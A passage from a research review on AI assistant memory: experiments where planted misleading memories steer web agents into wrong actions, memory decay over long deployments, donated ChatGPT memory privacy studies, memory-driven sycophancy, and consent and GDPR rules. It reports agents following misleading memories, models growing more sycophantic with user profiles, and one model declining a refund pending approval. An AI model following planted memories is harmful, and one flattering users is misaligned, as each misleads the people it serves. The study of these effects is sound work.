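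In one task, the agent has to add a product review. The helpful memory directs it to the product page. The misleading memory directs it to the account dashboard and includes a warning that the form on the product page often fails to load. This advice is wrong and may never have been right, so the results concern misleading memory in general. They apply to stale memory only to the extent that an agent treats an outdated procedure, such as a route through a site that has since been redesigned, in the same way.

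The memory appeared at the first step only, at every step, or from the third step onward. With Qwen3.5-27B, misleading advice at every step lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points, about 2.4 times the drop when it appeared only at the first step. Advice that began at the third step generally did less harm. Half the tasks took about seven steps or fewer, so the agent had often settled on an approach by that point.

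These figures come from 77 tasks that Chen and colleagues selected from a set of 684. They chose tasks where a memory at the first step had changed the outcome for Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, which makes memory look more influential than it is on ordinary tasks. On all 684 tasks, memories that the system had generated from earlier attempts, with no deliberate traps, lowered success by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and raised it by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

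An AI judge decided whether an agent's first action followed the misleading advice. Five models did so in 63% to 72% of tasks. For those runs, the researchers calculated the average loss,

L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ⁰ − yᵢᶜ),

where n is the number of runs that followed the advice, yᵢ⁰ is 1 if the agent completed task i without a memory and 0 if it failed, and yᵢᶜ is the same score with the misleading memory. Both success rates in the table cover only the tasks in which the agent followed the advice.

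| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with misleading memory | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

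Only the intervals for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B exclude zero, so the losses of the other three models could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues describe a "compliance trap", in which models follow bad advice about equally often but stronger models lose more. This is partly because a model that would have completed 49% of its tasks can lose more than one that would have completed 23%.

That doesn't fully explain the results on these tasks, because Qwen3.5-27B lost about half of its successes and Gemma 4 E4B lost about a tenth. Some of the difference may come from choosing tasks on which the Qwen models were sensitive to memory. But Gemini 3 Flash wasn't used to choose the tasks, and it still lost 40% of its successes.

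### A test with traps built in

To avoid selecting tasks by their results, Chen and colleagues built MemTrapBench, which has 231 longer tasks that each contain a trap. In one, the agent has to refund a customer to a particular destination, which it should choose from a menu before pressing the refund button. The misleading memory contains advice to press the prominent orange button straight away and a claim that the system will route the money correctly.

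The misleading memories lowered success from 22.5% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 32.9% to 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 10.8% to 1.3%, and Gemma 4 26B fell from 12.1% to 1.3%. Each model lost between 79% and 94% of its successes, so the stronger models' larger absolute losses on this benchmark mostly reflect their higher starting points.

The content of the memory affected success far more than its presence did. Helpful memories raised success by 25 to 31 points, while memory for an unrelated task on the same kind of site changed it by less than 3 points.

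The researchers also varied the memories to see which ones agents follow. On 32 tasks with a prominent wrong button, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 12.5% of the time when given one misleading memory that named real buttons. Success rose to 40.6% when the memory named buttons that didn't exist, and to 31.2% when it appeared alongside three others written for similar tasks. With both changes, success reached 62.5%, close to the model's 65.6% without memory. Misleading memories are therefore most harmful when their advice is specific, easy to carry out and the only advice available.

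Moving the memory from the standing instructions to the bottom of each page changed the damage by no more than half a point. This differs from the position effects in the Qwen3 experiment, perhaps because here the memory reappeared at every step.

Chen and colleagues argue that the main failure often begins at the first step where the agent sees the memory. MemTrapBench only partly supports this, because its memories describe a strategy and the trap may lie several steps ahead. The agents' first action followed the misleading advice in at most 8% of these tasks.

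Agents often returned to roughly their normal course after a detour, but too late to complete the task. Qwen3.5-27B recovered this way in 55% of its runs with misleading memory, but completed only 1.3% of the tasks. Once it had submitted the wrong form, correct actions couldn't undo the mistake.

Task length also seems to matter. On a third benchmark, whose tasks take only two or three steps, misleading memories had little or no effect.

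Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage from bad memories by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0 points. The model apparently became less likely to follow any memory.

Withholding memory until the agent had failed once worked better. With helpful memories, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate to 53.7%, about the same as supplying them from the start (53.2%). The method requires a reliable way to detect a failed first attempt, and a second attempt doesn't help if the first has already done harm, such as refunding the wrong account.

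### Degradation over a long deployment

In the experiments so far, researchers insert the wrong memory themselves. Over a long deployment, the memory system produces its own errors as it stores, condenses and replaces information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting decline "agent aging". The model stays the same, but the stored text it works from changes.

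Their benchmark, AgingBench, simulates a user's conversations over 50 sessions in settings such as household planning and software development. It checks the agent's answers at ten points along the way and distinguishes four causes of decline:

- In compression aging, a system loses details when it condenses its records.
- In interference aging, the right fact is still in the store, but similar facts crowd it out.
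- In revision aging, the agent answers with an old version of a fact that has changed.
- In maintenance aging, an event such as replacing the model that writes the memory causes further losses.

The table shows results for GPT-6 Luna with six memory systems. The last column is similar to stale-value reliance, but it includes any version of the fact other than the current one.

| Memory system | Facts missing after 50 sessions | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
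|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything often give outdated answers. The consolidated memory rarely did, but it had lost nearly all the facts that never changed. Its low rate in the last column is partly due to the scoring, because Zhu and colleagues don't count a completely forgotten fact as outdated.

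A better model helped much only when it wrote the memory itself. When the model managed its own notes, outdated answers fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 6% with GPT-6 Luna. With search over raw conversations, they fell only from 57% to 54%, because the search often failed to show the model the current version.

To find where these errors came from, the team reran the questions with parts of the system replaced by perfect versions. If accuracy rises with a perfect search of the same stored records, the original search caused some of the errors. If it rises further when the relevant parts of the original conversations replace the stored records, the system lost or distorted information when saving it. Any remaining errors come from how the model uses the evidence.

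Replacing the model could also damage the memory. When another model took over the consolidated memory from Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of early facts that remained in memory was 64 percentage points lower than in a matching run without the change. Zhu and colleagues found that even a model that is stronger overall can lose more facts when it takes over a memory that rewrites itself. A user might notice only that the assistant had become forgetful after an upgrade.

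Most of the benchmark's questions were direct requests for a fact. When the researchers embedded the same facts in tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, accuracy fell further. When the agent failed, it usually produced a draft that looked complete but had the value missing or wrong, and it asked the user in only a minority of failures. So the direct questions probably understate the problem. But the researchers packed many similar and changing facts into the 50 sessions, so the results don't show how quickly an ordinary user's assistant would become less accurate.

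### Causes of error, and agents that can check

The researchers compared the same tasks with and without misleading memory, so these experiments show that it causes errors. The errors have more than one cause. In AgingBench, the current fact often never reached the model. In the lake game and the Safety suite, the model had the current fact but followed the old one. On MemTrapBench, an early mistake sometimes couldn't be undone. Better search would help only in the first case, while removing outdated records before they reach the model would help mainly in the second.

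The evidence about features such as dates and labels comes mostly from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, reading fixed text. Hu and Ramachandran put the current calendar entry in the prompt, whereas a real agent has to decide to open the calendar. Testing with a fixed prompt therefore understates the harm if a confidently worded note makes checking seem unnecessary, but overstates it if the agent habitually checks before it books anything.

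There is limited evidence that frontier models can be more cautious. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents use tools with scrambled names and can save notes on what each tool does. In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the names had changed again. It deleted these notes, kept its record of the task's progress and prepared to work out the names again. A single episode can't show how often the model does this, or how often it discards notes that are still correct.

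Claude Opus 4.8 was cautious in a different way in *When Does Memory Help?*. Even with the full record of earlier sessions, it completed 75% of the customer-support tasks in which a value had changed, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them. Opus 4.8 recalled the latest refund amount correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claims. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although a shop might prefer an agent that does this.

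Opus 4.8 couldn't have checked the remembered values, because the benchmark's designers made sure that no tool revealed them. Researchers could test whether a frontier agent checks its memory by giving it the note about Room A and a working calendar that it has to open itself. They would need to record how often it opens the calendar and which room it books, and to include cases where the note is right and the calendar is out of date.

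## Studies that use real people's memories and conversations

Experiments with invented memories show how a model reacts to a note, but not which notes assistants actually keep about people. Researchers need records from real accounts to learn that. They also need real people to judge some aspects of the answers, because only a user can tell whether an answer reflects her own views.

### How people donate their chat histories

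Companies don't give outside researchers access to their users' memories, so researchers ask the users instead. In data donation, a person obtains their own records from a company and gives them to researchers with consent. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users this way. They recruited donors through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for payment. Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Donors requested a copy of their data from OpenAI under the right of access in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and gave it to the researchers.

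Such a copy contains the donor's conversations and a record of the tools ChatGPT used. At the time, ChatGPT saved memories through a tool called "bio", so the team searched for its entries and traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 donors. In the conversations that produced memories, about one message in 11 led ChatGPT to save something. The count may include memories that donors had deleted before they made their copies.

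The donors explicitly consented to research use. Dash and colleagues keep the data on secure servers, plan to delete it within three years of finishing the study, and have published their code but not the data. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the memories, through a university account with restrictions on training. They chose this model partly because the donors had held the original conversations with it.

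Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a larger set of donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Consenting participants from the paid-task site Clickworker exported their histories in February 2026, uploaded them and stated their age, gender and country. Software then removed account details and replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. After dropping people who had written ten messages or fewer, Zaman and Hoque had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 donors. They analysed these with an open model on their own computing cluster, so they didn't have to send health conversations to another company.

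Donors differ from typical users. Nearly three-quarters of the donors in the first study were men, and about three-quarters in the second were under 35. They also had to find and use the export function, which Zaman and Hoque acknowledge favours people with technical skills. People with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share them, which would make counts of sensitive memories too low. But both studies excluded light users, who probably have fewer memories of any kind.

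These studies may be hard to repeat. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's exports no longer contained memory entries by September 2026. By then, OpenAI had made a continually updated summary the default. The counts below therefore describe the older list of saved memories.

### What ChatGPT saved

ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these memories without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory" and found them in only 84 cases, or 4%. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and got 4.6%. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, counted 12,112 memories from 766 donors and found signs of a request in 0.6%. His count isn't independent of Zaman and Hoque's, because both papers report 766 users with memories and cite the same collection.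 Their figures probably differ because a keyword search also counts messages that contain phrases such as "note that" for unrelated reasons.

Some donors may have liked ChatGPT saving memories they hadn't requested. OpenAI's help page said that it might save useful details without being asked, but the logs don't show which donors knew this.

GPT-4o labeled 28% of the memories in the first study as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion. About a third of donors had a memory about their health, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories.

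The same study found psychological information in 52% of memories, though most of it was less intimate than that term suggests. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological memories, or about 7% of all memories. One described a user who sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

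Garimella's results are similar. About 65% of the memories he examined held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. He classed 84 memories, from 46 people, as highly sensitive. ChatGPT had saved one student's database username and password from a homework exercise, and other memories listed psychiatric drugs with their doses. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories, for less than $10. He calls the analysis a first pass and warns that the results may contain errors.

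Memories that seem harmless individually can identify a person when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user in Berlin who is a senior data engineer at a named company and whose wife, also named, is expecting their second child. GPT-5 rated 83% of the 577 donors with at least three memories as at medium risk of re-identification, and 2.3% as at high risk. These ratings are the model's estimates and do not come from attempts to identify people.

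### Other people in a donor's records

Garimella also found that 703 memories (5.8%), from 205 of the 766 donors, contained identifying details about someone other than the user, including children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of ex-partners. A donor who agrees to share her own records can't agree on behalf of her ex-husband, who probably doesn't know that ChatGPT stored something about him or that a university now has a copy.

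Full conversations probably contain much more about other people than the memories do, because the memories condense only a small part of what was said. A researcher who needs only the memories could have donors extract those entries on their own computers and upload nothing else. However, the researcher could not then check the memories against what the donor wrote.

Zaman and Hoque report personal health information in about 21% of conversations. In roughly 40% of these, the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or occupation, given as background to a health question. About a quarter concerned habits such as diet and exercise, 16% described symptoms, and 8% mentioned stigmatized conditions such as HIV or mental illness.

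The total may be too high because Zaman and Hoque instructed their model to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. If a parent asked about a child's fever without mentioning the child, the model would count the message as a disclosure about the parent. The researchers reviewed 200 cases and agreed with the model on 94%, but they only checked whether it had followed their rules, so the review would not have caught errors caused by the rules themselves.

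They also argue that memory concentrates health information, citing its presence in 41% of memory records, but their own risk scores don't support this. The model was supposed to give the lowest score only to text with no personal health data, and about 82% of memory records received that score. The other 18% scored higher, a slightly smaller share than in the conversations. High or extreme risk scores made up 3.6% of both. The 41% may include many memories that merely state the user's age or job, because that category made up 62% of the supposed health disclosures in memory.

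### How often stored memories are wrong or outdated

Dash and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's memories matched what the donors had written. They used GPT-4o to compare each memory with the donor's history, including earlier memories. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. Another 5% had weak support, and 4% had no support or contradicted the history. In a check of 50 memories, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

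The paper's summary gives a different figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's words. The paper defines this measure as the share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the donor's history. Common words appear in almost any long history, so the figure is weak evidence that the memories are accurate. The overlap fell to 47% when the team compared each memory only with the message that triggered it.

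The 9% of memories with weak or no support isn't an error rate either, because some of those memories may be correct. For example, ChatGPT could have taken a user's name from an uploaded CV, which GPT-4o couldn't see. When one donor asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated that memory as weakly supported, but it is probably true. Well-supported memories can also be wrong, for example when ChatGPT records a friend's details as the user's own.

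Well-supported memories can also go out of date. For example, one memory that GPT-4o rated as a good paraphrase recorded that a donor was preparing for a job interview. None of the three studies measured how many memories were out of date. Garimella had GPT-5 look for contradictions among each person's memories, which might have revealed some outdated ones, but his post doesn't report how many contradictions it found.

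Dash and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT tends to save lasting information, because it saved many more desires and intentions than emotions and perceptions. But these categories are a poor guide to how long a memory stays true. For example, a memory that someone intends to change jobs is out of date once they find a new job.

Researchers can't answer the question from chat logs alone, because people don't always tell ChatGPT when their lives change. They could show donors their own memories and ask whether each is true now, used to be true or was never true. With the date of each memory, they could also estimate how quickly different kinds of facts go out of date. If 80% of home addresses that were correct when saved a year ago are still correct, the rate of change λ in the earlier calculation would be −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 per year.

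### Two weeks of real conversations

Donated logs can't show how memory changed an answer, because they don't include what ChatGPT would have replied without it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared replies with and without memory, using real conversations they collected themselves. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 US colleges used the researchers' chatbot in place of their usual assistant. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini and kept each student's messages in one long conversation. Students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from budgeting and coursework to emotional well-being.

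In the consent form, the team promised to keep individual messages confidential and publish only aggregate results. Participants could remove any message from the study, and six of them removed 14 in total. Anyone who withdrew would have their data deleted but would lose the $75 payment. The form said OpenAI would process the messages. The team later also gave the conversations to models from Anthropic and Google, which the form didn't mention.

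The main test used ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and used ChatGPT to shorten the posts and remove personal details. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

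Five models answered each question with no context and with three kinds of context:

- Synthetic conversations came from a public collection of chats that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks. The team combined them at random to match the length of each participant's history.
- Real conversations were the participant's own two weeks of chat.
- A memory profile was a description of the participant's personality, in at most 20 sentences, that a model had drawn from those conversations.

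The table gives the change in sycophantic answers in percentage points. "Unclear" marks changes that could be due to chance.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (unclear) | +2.1 (unclear) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (unclear) | +2.8 (unclear) |
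| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (unclear) |

The statistical model behind the last two columns lets the effect vary with gender and politics, so the figures strictly apply only to the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so the averages are probably similar. But the result for GPT-5.1 depends on the method. In a second analysis that combined all the context types, its increase with a memory profile was 5.8 points and unlikely to be chance.

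The rates without context may also overstate sycophancy. The forum judged the original posts, which contained more detail than the short versions. One short version describes someone who comes home from work to find a friend's guests still there and asks whether it's wrong to want some quiet. A sensible adviser could say it isn't wrong. The missing detail matters less for the changes in the table, since every condition used the same questions.

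### What the synthetic conversations reproduced

Synthetic conversations raised sycophancy about as much as real ones in GPT-4.1 mini and produced most of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers who used only real conversations could easily have attributed these effects to the models' knowledge of the user, when much of the change came from the presence of a long conversation in the context.

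Results from synthetic and real conversations differed more for the other models whose sycophancy changed. GPT-5.1 became less sycophantic with synthetic conversations but not with real ones. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy increased more with real conversations, but Llama produced nonsense with many of the long contexts, and the team excluded 55% of its synthetic conversations and 38% of its real ones. Its two figures therefore come from different selections of conversations.

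The experiment also doesn't directly compare real and invented people, because the synthetic conversations contained no personal details and so differed from the real ones in subject as well as origin. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, invented personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement, while technical text slightly lowered it. Invented conversations covering two weeks of a student's life might therefore have matched the real ones more closely.

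The largest increases in sycophancy came from the memory profiles, but the experiment had no synthetic profiles to compare them with. Unlike the real conversations, the profiles came with an instruction to base the answer on the user's personality. Claude Sonnet 4's sycophancy rose by about 2 points when it was given participants' conversations and 33 points when it was given profiles of the same people. The shorter format, the focus on personality and the instruction could each have contributed. Giving the model another person's profile with the same instruction would show how much of the increase depends on the user's own details. Jain and colleagues found no sign that models agreed more when they understood the user's personality better, which suggests that an invented profile might have had much the same effect.

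### Whether political answers matched users' views

Jain and colleagues also studied whether the models' explanations of political topics reflected the user's own views. Each participant read pairs of answers about policy areas such as immigration and taxes. One answer in each pair used the participant's conversations as context, and the other had no context. Without knowing which was which, the participant rated on a four-point scale how close each answer was to their views.

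On average, the conversations made no clear difference for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 mini. Participants also rated the accuracy of each model's guess at their politics. When they rated a guess very accurate, the model shifted further towards their views than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers didn't control how much each person revealed about politics, so people whose views were easy to guess may also differ in other ways.

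Participants rated the two answers in a pair differently 48% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that context changes answers in ways users notice, but some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Having participants also rate a second answer generated without context would have shown how much.

### A randomised trial with personal profiles

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) tested whether information about a real user makes an assistant more helpful. They had 331 people write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. Participants first completed questionnaires about themselves and an interview with an AI about their experience and way of working. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an assistant that had all, some or none of this information.

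People with the fully personalised assistant wrote better campaigns, by 0.59 points on a scale where campaigns written by AI alone scored 8 out of 10. An AI judge gave these scores, which correlated well with ratings from 200 human experts (r = 0.72). The advantage disappeared when the researchers had the campaigns scored against criteria for an unrelated task, which makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred a more polished style. The partly personalised assistant had no clear advantage in quality.

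The evidence that personalisation makes work more creative is weaker. The creativity score, which measured how far a campaign differed from the average one, was almost the same with the fully personalised assistant (52.3) as with the generic one (53.7). Personalisation showed a large advantage only among the best third of campaigns. Since it also affected which campaigns reached that third, the groups within it may not be comparable.

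Participants trusted the personalised assistant more, but they couldn't reliably tell whether their assistant was personalised. About 90% of people with a personalised assistant thought it was tailored to them, and so did 72% of those with the generic one. Most ordinary users could therefore say in a survey that their assistant remembers them well, even if its memory has little influence on its answers.

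The trial also shows that researchers can combine real personal information with random assignment. The researchers collected the profiles before the task, so outdated facts were probably rare. But no group received someone else's profile, so the trial can't separate the value of accurate information about the user from that of a more detailed prompt.

### Realism, control and privacy

Real data often contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The 2,050 memories that Dash and colleagues studied come from 65 people, and one person's memories tend to be alike. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

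n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of memories, m is the average number per person and ρ measures how alike one person's memories are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Here m is about 31.5. If ρ were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the 2,050 memories would be worth about 500 independent ones. The margin of error on the 28% with personal data would grow from about 2 points to about 4. It would be larger still if a few heavy users supplied many of the memories.

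Privacy limits what other researchers can verify. Dash and colleagues won't release their donors' data and Garimella can't redistribute his, so anyone who doubts the labels has to collect new donations. Jain and colleagues published their questions and instructions but not the conversations. Their participants knew from the start that researchers would collect what they typed. This is fairer than asking for old chats, but participants may have kept their most private questions for another chatbot.

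Researchers can still use counts from real records to make synthetic experiments more realistic, without using the text itself. The profiles in *PersistBench* had 4 to 16 memories each. Garimella's donors who had memories averaged about 16, and those in the study by Dash and colleagues averaged about 32, so tests with larger profiles would be closer to the accounts of regular users. Researchers can also use the counts to decide how many invented memories should concern preferences, health or other people.

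Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate the way ChatGPT writes memories, using examples from five donors. Human raters found the imitations very similar to the originals in 78% to 84% of cases. A researcher could run invented conversations through such a model to produce synthetic memories with realistic wording. But a model trained on donors' memories may repeat some of their details, so publishing it could expose the donors.

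The team used the same approach to build Attribution Shield, which rewrites a message before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a small test, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewritten messages to be less revealing about the user. The researchers didn't report whether ChatGPT then saved fewer sensitive memories, which would be the more direct test.

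## Consent and privacy rules for memory experiments

The rules for a memory experiment depend mainly on whether a real person takes part or appears in the data. A researcher who changes the library branch in the notes about Elena Marsh, the invented translator, needs nobody's permission. Making the same change to the notes of a real translator's assistant could send her to the wrong branch, and two sets of rules may apply. The Common Rule covers research on people that US federal agencies conduct or fund, and many American universities apply it to their other research on people too. The GDPR covers organisations in the EU that use personal data, and some elsewhere that serve or monitor people in the EU.

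The table assumes a university team that follows both sets of rules. National laws and individual ethics boards can ask for more.

| Design | Ethics review | Consent | Debriefing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user in a test environment | Good practice to confirm that none is needed | Not needed | Not needed | Good practice |
| Invented user on a commercial account | Same, but required if real people receive the output | Not needed unless real people take part | Not needed unless real people take part | Good practice |
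| Donated real data | Required for collection; reuse may be exempt | Required for collection; reuse may be exempt | Good practice | Required under the GDPR once the research no longer needs identifiable data |
| Changed memory in a real person's assistant | Required | Required, apart from narrow waivers | Good practice, and a usual condition of approval if the study misleads people | Same as for donated data; restoring the memory is good practice |

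### Invented users

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Elena Marsh isn't a real person, so an experiment on her memory in a test environment has no human subject. The GDPR protects only real people, so it doesn't apply to her either.

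Real people can still take part in such a study as raters. Someone who marks whether an answer names the Harbour branch provides information about the answer. She may become a human subject if she also reports how much she trusts the assistant, because that is information about herself. Many universities don't let researchers decide this alone, so it is sensible to ask the ethics office before starting.

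Jarin and colleagues' deletion tests used an invented user on a commercial account. Such a user is also not a human subject, but the experiment takes place on another organisation's system, and the provider's terms may forbid false registration details or automated use. A researcher who breaks those terms could lose the account.

Employees of the provider may also read the conversations. Christakis compared five major chatbots and found that every provider trains on consumer chats by default and reserves the right to have people review them. A reviewer could therefore spend time on an invented confession of self-harm, believing it to be real. Researchers can switch off training before the first message, but they should also avoid the feedback buttons, because with at least two providers one click overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. Deleting the account afterwards is good practice,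 though some reviewed chats may remain for up to three years.

The design becomes riskier if the assistant can send email or post online. A real landlord who receives a message from a fictional tenant hasn't agreed to take part in research. The researchers can avoid this by using only email addresses they own.

### Donated records and the Common Rule

A team that asks users for their chat histories interacts with them and obtains private information, so it needs ethics review and normally their consent. Another team that later reuses those files may qualify for an exemption. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* gives the heading of this exemption as "Secondary research for which consent is not required".

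The exemption, in section 46.104(d)(4) of the Common Rule, requires at least one of four conditions to be met, and two are likely to matter here. One is that the information is publicly available. The other is that the investigator records it so that no one can readily identify the subjects, and doesn't contact them or try to re-identify them. The remaining two concern health data under US privacy law and certain government data.

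A spreadsheet that counts each donor's memories by subject could easily meet the condition about recording. Full conversations would have a much harder time meeting it, because people mention their employers, families and illnesses in passing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule*, federal agencies are also supposed to review what counts as identifiable at least every four years, because methods of identification improve.

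### Why removing names isn't enough

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a researcher has to consider every means of identification that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) restates this test. The regulation does not apply to anonymous data. If a team replaces names with codes and keeps the list linking the two, the data is pseudonymised and remains personal data for that team.

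A short calculation shows how few details it takes to identify someone without her name. Let N be the population of a city and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the shares of residents with three traits. If the traits are independent, the expected number of residents with all three is

k = N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

Suppose that in a city of 600,000, one resident in 1,000 is a translator, one in 200 is expecting a child and one in 300 has type 1 diabetes. Then k, the expected number of residents with all three details, is 0.01. A real record containing all three therefore almost certainly describes only one person in that city, and a colleague could recognise her.

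The EU's Court of Justice has held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), this can happen when an independent recipient has no means reasonably likely to identify anyone. For example, coded survey scores might not be personal data for a university that receives them without the key. Chat memories, however, often contain enough detail for the recipient to identify the person.

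### GDPR principles and stale memories

The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply once a memory counts as personal data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Research counts as a compatible use if it has suitable safeguards. Data minimisation limits researchers to the data they need, so a study of how often assistants save health information shouldn't collect years of complete conversations if labelled memory entries would answer the question.

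Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Researchers need an exception to use them, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research with safeguards. A memory can fall into a special category without naming a diagnosis. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inference can qualify if it indirectly reveals someone's health. A likely example is a note that a user needs parking near the dialysis clinic every Tuesday.

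Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research, including pseudonymisation where it suits the purpose and anonymous data where that would be enough. With these safeguards in place, researchers can store data for longer and may get exceptions from some individual rights. For instance, Article 14 normally requires an organisation to inform people whose data came from someone else. A research team may not have to inform everyone mentioned in a donor's chats if this would take disproportionate effort, but it still has to protect their information.

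The accuracy principle is directly relevant to stale memories. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. Whether a memory is inaccurate depends on its purpose. If a user moves from Seattle to Portland, the note "The user lives in Seattle" is inaccurate when the assistant uses it to suggest shops, but "In March, the user lived in Seattle" remains accurate as history. A provider that stores the date and marks old facts as past would therefore have a better case that it follows the principle than one that presents everything as current. Because the duty is to take reasonable steps, a missed update isn't necessarily a breach, especially if the user never mentioned the change.

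The amendments the EU was considering had not become law by 24 November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position on the package, called the Digital Omnibus, on 21 October. Negotiations couldn't yet begin because the European Parliament had no position of its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

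The EU Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, clarify when coded data still identifies someone, and add a common definition of scientific research with limited exemptions. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb believes the clarification would in effect narrow the definition of personal data by leaving many user IDs outside the GDPR.

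Parliament approved a separate change on 24 November, in a package called Omnibus IV. According to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026), it would exempt some companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register of how they use personal data, but duties for high-risk activities would remain. The Council still has to approve the change formally, according to Entrevue's *European Union*. It would probably make little difference to a study of health memories, which is likely to count as high-risk.

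### Changing a real person's memory

Changing a note in someone's assistant for research is an intervention under the Common Rule, because it manipulates that person's environment. One exemption covers benign behavioural interventions on adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to embarrass anyone. The study must also meet at least one of the further conditions listed in the University of Northern Colorado's *Exempt Comparison Chart*, such as recording the results so that nobody can readily identify the participants.

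A half-hour session with an outdated note about a favourite restaurant could qualify. A study that altered notes for two weeks in an AI assistant someone uses for work probably couldn't, because it isn't brief and the researchers can't foresee every question they will ask the assistant.

The exemption allows deception only if participants agree beforehand that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purpose. They can therefore consent to the researchers altering memories without knowing which ones. Outside the exemption, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research wouldn't be practicable otherwise and the waiver wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare. The board may also require the researchers to explain the study afterwards.

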